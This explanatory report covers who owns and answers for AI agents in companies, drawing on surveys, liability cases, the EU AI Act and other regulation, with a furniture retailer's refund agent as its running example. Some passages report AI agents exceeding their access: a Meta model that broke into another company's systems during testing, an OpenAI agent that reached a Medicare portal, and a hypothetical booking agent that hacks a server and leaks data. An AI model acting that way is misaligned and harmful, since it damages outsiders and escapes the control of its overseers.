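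Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026) includes a survey of IT professionals in which 85 per cent said that every agent and automated workflow in their IT organisation has a named, accountable owner, but only 42 per cent said accountability is clear. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43 per cent reported named owners for every agent and workflow but not clear accountability.

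Ivanti sells IT management software and warns that people may be biased when they assess their own organisations. The exact meaning of the 42 per cent is also uncertain, because Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* describes it as the share who say accountability "holds up in practice", which is a stricter test than whether accountability is clear. The question covered agents inside IT departments, and ownership may well be less clear for a refund agent, which involves several departments.

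A survey by IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search asked CISOs how optimistic they were about managing AI risk over the next two years. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of the optimists said their company had clearly defined who owns AI governance, compared with 40 per cent of the pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to control the AI security budget (81 per cent compared with 50 per cent). This supports the idea that owners need a budget as well as the title. But the survey had only 113 respondents, so the smaller group had at most 56 people, and CISOs who are optimistic by temperament may describe both the future and their company's organisation favourably.

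In a much broader MIT AI Risk Initiative study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate how responsible seven types of actor are for addressing 24 risks. Over three rounds, the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. They gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

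| Study | Date of survey | Who ran or paid for it | Who answered | Finding on ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | January 2026 | Cloud Security Alliance, with Aembit's money | 228 IT and security professionals | No group is responsible in more than 28% of answers |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | January to April 2026 | IBM, with Oxford Economics | 2,000 technology executives | Two-thirds are accountable for systems they don't fully control |
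| Ivanti | February and March 2026 | Ivanti, through Ravn Research | 1,500 IT professionals | 85% report named owners, 42% clear accountability |
| Lagonsin | April and May 2026 | IANS and Artico Search | 113 CISOs | 74% of optimists and 40% of pessimists report clear ownership |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Research team funded by Commonwealth Bank of Australia | 272 AI experts | Developers and governance bodies are most responsible |

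The study compares types of organisation and concerns risks such as cyberattacks and the concentration of power, so its experts' ratings don't help the retailer choose between its CIO and its head of customer service. Its definition of responsibility is more useful. Saeri and colleagues divide it into obligation (who should lead the effort), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). For the refund agent, customer service has the obligation, IT has most of the capability, and the developer who chose the dispatch date had the causal influence. Appointing the head of customer service as owner will achieve little unless the retailer also gives them some of IT's capability.

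### Does clear ownership reduce incidents?

None of these studies shows that it does. The nearest evidence is IBM's (2026) announcement that organisations that build control into their AI systems have 25 per cent fewer incidents. These incidents were unintended or harmful events that required human correction, and the surveyed organisations averaged 54 in the past year.

Ownership is only one of seven features in IBM's measure of governance. The others are access controls, activity monitoring, ways to override an agent, risk assessment before launch, rollback procedures and a formal governance framework. A company could have fewer incidents because its access controls are good, even if nobody knows who owns its agents. The IBM Institute for Business Value also warns that the associations it found do not prove causation.

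Okta claims that companies with more mature identity governance contain rogue agents faster, but this claim is about how quickly companies respond to incidents, not how many they have. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) announces a study with Google Cloud, but its headline result is about readiness, and a company that feels ready can still have incidents.

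A study that only compared companies would be hard to interpret, even if it measured ownership separately. A company that assigns owners carefully probably also tests its agents carefully and gives them safer work. A company might also appoint owners because it has just had a bad incident, which would make ownership look harmful.

Appointing owners also changes how many incidents a company notices. Suppose the retailer's agents make 100 serious mistakes a year and the retailer detects 30 of them. After it appoints owners, the agents make 80 mistakes, but the owners look harder and detect 48. Detected mistakes have risen by 60 per cent, although actual mistakes have fallen by 20 per cent.

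IBM also reports that organisations with the most engineered form of control run 16 times as many agents as those with manual governance. If this figure and the 25 per cent compare the same groups, and IBM counted incidents per organisation, the better-governed group had about 95 per cent fewer incidents per agent. A difference this large suggests that the groups differ in other ways, perhaps including what they count as an agent.

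An experiment would give better evidence. A company with 200 agents could choose 100 at random and give each an owner with a budget, a way to stop the agent and access to its logs. Six months later, auditors who don't know which agents had owners could check a sample of runs from both groups. No company appears to have published such a test.

The case for clear ownership is mostly practical. Somebody has to decide whether to stop a misbehaving agent, and the decision takes longer if people must first work out who should make it.

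### When several organisations are involved

On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta attributed the breach to Irregular, an independent company that tests its models, according to Gold's (2026) CNN report, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta said Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access through a misconfiguration. The model then exploited a security hole in the other company's systems. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* cites a report that the model also altered the other company's internal environment.

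Irregular said this was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. It also said that no issues remained open and that it was preparing a paper on how to run such tests safely.

Meta's explanation gives a cause for the breach but doesn't identify who owned the risk. Irregular set up the test environment and notified Meta of the breach, so it was probably in the best position to prevent or stop it. But Meta decided to have the model tested, chose the contractor, and could have asked for proof that the model had no route to the internet. Someone at Meta should have owned the risk that the contractor would make a mistake, and someone may have. Meta was still investigating when it confirmed the breach, and it promised to publish a full account.

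If Irregular is right, the same fault affected models from both Anthropic and Meta. A supplier can repeat one mistake across all its customers, so a company's contract should require the supplier to report relevant faults even when they first appear at another customer.

The retailer would face a similar problem if a contractor tested its refund agent and accidentally connected it to the live payment service. Before the test, each company could name someone who can stop it, and the two should agree who will notify anyone the agent harms. The company that Meta's model broke into presumably had no part in planning the test, so it would have depended on someone else to tell it what had happened.

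Notice can take a long time. SBS News reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. These dates don't show whether OpenAI discovered the access late or knew about it early and took weeks to report it. Better logs and monitoring would help with late discovery. If the delay came after discovery, a named person with a duty to notify outsiders would have helped more. (Whether the law sets a deadline is a separate question.)

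In either case, an owner's responsibilities should extend to systems the agent was never meant to reach. If a record lists only the agent's approved systems, nobody is responsible for calling the operator of any other system the agent reaches.

### The ownership record

A company can fit the essentials on one page per agent. For the retailer's refund agent, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
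|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service, with the deputy head as substitute |
| Purpose | Decide claims for furniture that arrived damaged |
| Reach | Orders, delivery dates, customers' emails and the refund program |
| Permitted actions | Refund up to 500 euros for damage reported within 14 days of delivery, and send larger refunds to a manager |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or refund rule change |
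| Who can stop it | The customer service duty manager can pause refunds, and IT security can revoke the agent's credentials |

The owner should be a person rather than a department, so that there is someone to contact, and should have a substitute to cover absences. If the owner changes jobs, the agent should stop until someone else accepts the role, which gives the department a good reason to find a successor quickly.

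The entry for reach should list everything the agent's credentials allow, including access it doesn't need. If they also let the agent change prices, the record should show that until someone removes the permission. The retailer can then compare the agent's reach with its permitted actions to find access it should remove. It also makes sense to name someone who will notify customers, suppliers or strangers if the agent harms them.

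IBM recommends a registry that lists every agent in live use, its owner, what it can access and how the company monitors it. An agent that has no owner or that nobody can stop shouldn't go into use. Software can enforce this rule by refusing credentials to any agent without a complete record, but it can't confirm that the named owner has read the record.

Keeping records current is harder than creating them. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 113 CISOs, 60 per cent of organisations keep a formal register of approved AI tools, but only 23 per cent periodically audit or recertify their AI inventory. Many registers are probably out of date. One tool can also run dozens of agents with different owners and permissions, so a register of approved tools doesn't identify the individual agents.

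At each review, the owner should confirm that they still accept the risk, and someone should compare the listed permissions with the agent's actual ones. The retailer can also test the last field by asking the duty manager to pause the agent on a quiet morning, timing how long refunds take to stop, and checking whether any already in progress still went through.

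## What does the law require of an organisation that deploys agents?

An ownership record shows who at the furniture retailer answers for its refund agent, but what the retailer owes a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused depends on liability law. Other laws may require the retailer to put a named person in charge of overseeing the agent, or to keep certain records. These duties are largely independent of each other. The retailer may still have to compensate a customer even if it has a trained overseer and complete logs, and it can break the law by deleting logs too soon even if its agent has never harmed anyone.

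### Liability for what a chatbot says

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, failed to get the reduction, and claimed 880 Canadian dollars.

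Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That description is the tribunal's, although The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* attributes it to the airline. The tribunal considered the chatbot part of the website and Air Canada responsible for everything on it. It said customers did not have to check one part of the website against another, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 dollars in damages.

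The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so courts do not have to follow it. Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the ruling does not settle whether a company that had taken such care would be liable. Air Canada also gave no evidence of how its chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on.

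A German clinic made a fuller defence in May 2026, after its chatbot falsely stated that the clinic's two managing directors, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic surgery. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Hamm to forbid such claims. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided on its answers, and that the outside firm that built it had trained it only on accurate texts.

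The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool over which the clinic had enough control. As evidence, it noted that the clinic had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The clinic was also responsible for its contractor, and it should have foreseen before launch that patients would ask about the doctors' qualifications.

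This ruling goes further than *Moffatt*, because the court considered the autonomy argument in detail and held the clinic responsible under competition law without having to find it negligent. But no patient was claiming damages. The court banned the false claims and ordered the clinic to pay the costs of the case and 260 euros plus interest for the association's warning letter. It also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final as of June.

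### Liability for what an agent does

Both cases concerned statements. The clinic's chatbot also let patients book appointments, but nobody had complained about a booking.

*Amazon v. Perplexity*, which a US federal appeals court decided on 4 August 2026, concerns a web browser with an AI assistant that can carry out tasks on Amazon's site for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity, which makes the browser, that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

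Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the outcome depended on how the assistant was built. The assistant took screenshots of the user's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. The assistant was a tool, so the user had accessed Amazon's site. The court therefore lifted an order that had kept the assistant out of the store.

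Like *Moffatt*, the ruling does not treat software as a separate party, but here that protected the company that made the agent. It is less reassuring for a deployer, because if the retailer used such an assistant to order stock, the retailer or its employee would probably be the user who accessed the supplier's site. The court was reluctant to expose people to criminal liability for using an AI browser, but it left website owners free to enforce their terms of service as contracts. The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it might rule differently on an agent that contacts a website from its maker's own servers.

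In an earlier US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening tools had discriminated against him. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*, the court let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its tools. "Agent" here is the legal term for a person or company that acts for another. That theory could make a supplier liable for decisions its customers delegated to it, but it would not necessarily relieve the customers of liability. The court had not decided whether the tools discriminated.

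The same area of law may determine whether an AI agent can commit a company to a contract. Suppose the invoice agent renews the document-signing subscription. Under the principles Mondaq describes, the vendor could argue that the company's own conduct made it reasonable to believe the agent had authority. If the company had repeatedly let the agent renew other subscriptions, it might have given the agent real authority. If the company knew about the renewal and kept using the service, it might have accepted the contract after the fact. An internal limit on the agent's task might not release the company from the contract if the vendor didn't know about the limit.

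The law is unsettled in harder cases. The Business Times describes an example from a May 2026 discussion paper by a working group in Singapore, in which an agent has to book a class at midnight. A server is down and the agent can't reach its user's data, so it hacks the server and leaks other people's information. Negligence usually requires that someone could have foreseen this kind of harm, and it is unclear which of the companies involved should have foreseen it. US anti-hacking law requires intent, and Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports law firms' view that no court has yet considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

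Under a US bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability when those agents hack something. Two senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026, and it is not law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine whether the provider or the deployer bears a loss, but it generally can't stop an injured outsider from suing either of them.

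### Oversight and records under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on oversight and records apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act has no separate category for agents and classifies systems mainly by their purpose. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include filtering job applications, evaluating employees and assessing people's creditworthiness. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, is also high-risk.

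An agent that pays invoices or refunds damaged furniture is in neither group, even if it could lose its company a lot of money. These rules are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not companies' finances, so many consequential actions fall outside them.

A system on the Annex III list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or performance at work.

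An amendment known as the AI Omnibus has postponed most of these duties, so the August 2026 start date given in older articles is out of date. The new date for systems on the Annex III list is 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review, and for AI in regulated products it is 2 August 2028. Other parts of the Act have applied since 2 August 2026, including a duty to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. That duty could cover the refund agent if it writes to customers.

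Three articles divide the work between providers and deployers.

| Article | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (logs) | Build the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | No separate duty |
| 14 (human oversight) | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it | Carry out any oversight measures the provider has left to the deployer |
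| 26 (use) | No separate duty | Follow the instructions, assign overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs |

Article 26 requires overseers to be people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The retailer could not meet this duty by naming a department or appointing a clerk who isn't allowed to overrule the agent. But the Act does not require the overseer to accept the risk or hold a budget, so an overseer need not be a risk owner. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though awareness may not be enough to overcome it.

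Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If the agent runs in a supplier's cloud, the supplier may hold the logs, and providers have a similar duty under the Act to keep them. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies what they must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A log could probably satisfy the article without including the prompt or the documents the model received, which an investigator would need to judge a decision.

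A deployer can also take on the provider's duties, for example by giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. A company might do this by writing a prompt that tells an AI office assistant to rank job applicants.

Official guidance is still incomplete. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. In July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* listed further guidelines on risk management and quality management as still to come.

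### Bank managers and robot bosses

The EU Act requires oversight of particular systems, whereas Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named people at financial firms responsible for areas of the business. A bank therefore doesn't have to name a senior manager for each agent. But Finn, Stringer and Nakvi explain in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that these managers must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to meet their responsibilities. If an agent wrongly refuses loans, the manager responsible for lending may have to explain what they did to prevent it.

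Nobody has yet defined what counts as reasonable steps for an agent. A parliamentary committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish guidance on this by the end of 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July, left the regime unchanged. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI, and to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year.

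US bank regulators' newest guidance on models does not cover agents. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their main guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank suffers losses from a faulty or misused model. The new version is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

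The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, according to an FDIC release quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the regulators' general expectations continue to apply, so banks still have to manage the risks of their agents. But the guidance doesn't specify who should oversee an agent or which records a bank should keep.

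California has regulated one type of decision instead. Under the No Robo Bosses Act, signed on 30 September 2026, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the employee in writing. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* gives 1 July 2027 as the start date and notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". Without a definition, an employer might claim that a manager who spent ten seconds on each case made the decision.

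National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software reviews timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds they were on protected leave, so the employer may not use the result. The reviewer needed the file because the timecards alone would have confirmed the absences. But the law lets reviewers corroborate a result with the data the system used "or other relevant" information, so some employers may have them check only the timecards.

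Singapore's framework, which recommends how to divide duties among teams, is voluntary.

### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose the furniture retailer, which operates in the EU, buys an agent to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. The agent scores each application, rejects the lower-scoring half and invites the rest to an interview.

The agent is high-risk because it filters job applications. The exemption for minor tasks is very unlikely to apply, since scoring people on their work history is probably profiling. From 2 December 2027, the supplier and the retailer will therefore have the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26. If the retailer had built the agent itself, it would have the supplier's duties as well as its own.

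Other laws already apply. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, which may well include rejecting a job applicant. Discrimination law also still applies to employers when software makes the rejection.

California's new law would not cover this agent even if the jobs were in California. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the law applies to discipline and dismissal, and the governor vetoed a broader version in 2025 that also covered hiring.

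The table shows what the EU Act will require for this agent and what it leaves open.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What the retailer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Competent overseers with authority to overrule the agent | How many rejections they reread, and how carefully |
| Logs | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Whether to keep more detail, or keep it longer |
| Accuracy | An appropriate level, which the supplier must state | How many good applicants it is willing to lose |
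| Input data | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, where the retailer controls them | Which facts about an applicant should count most |
| Applicants | Notice that the retailer uses the system, and in many cases an explanation on request | Whether to offer a second look to people who narrowly missed an interview |

Suppose the agent gives most weight to years of warehouse experience, but the retailer's best packers have come from restaurant kitchens. The agent rejects nearly all the cooks who apply, even though they are the people the retailer would most like to hire. The retailer has trained its overseers, kept its logs and informed the applicants, so it may still have met every legal duty if the criterion doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

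The overseers may not notice the mistake, because each rejected cook does lack warehouse experience. The head of the warehouse could find it by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants, hiring some of them and comparing their work with that of the people the agent chose. That could easily take a year, so the retailer would need to keep some records longer than the Act's six-month minimum, as far as data protection law allows.
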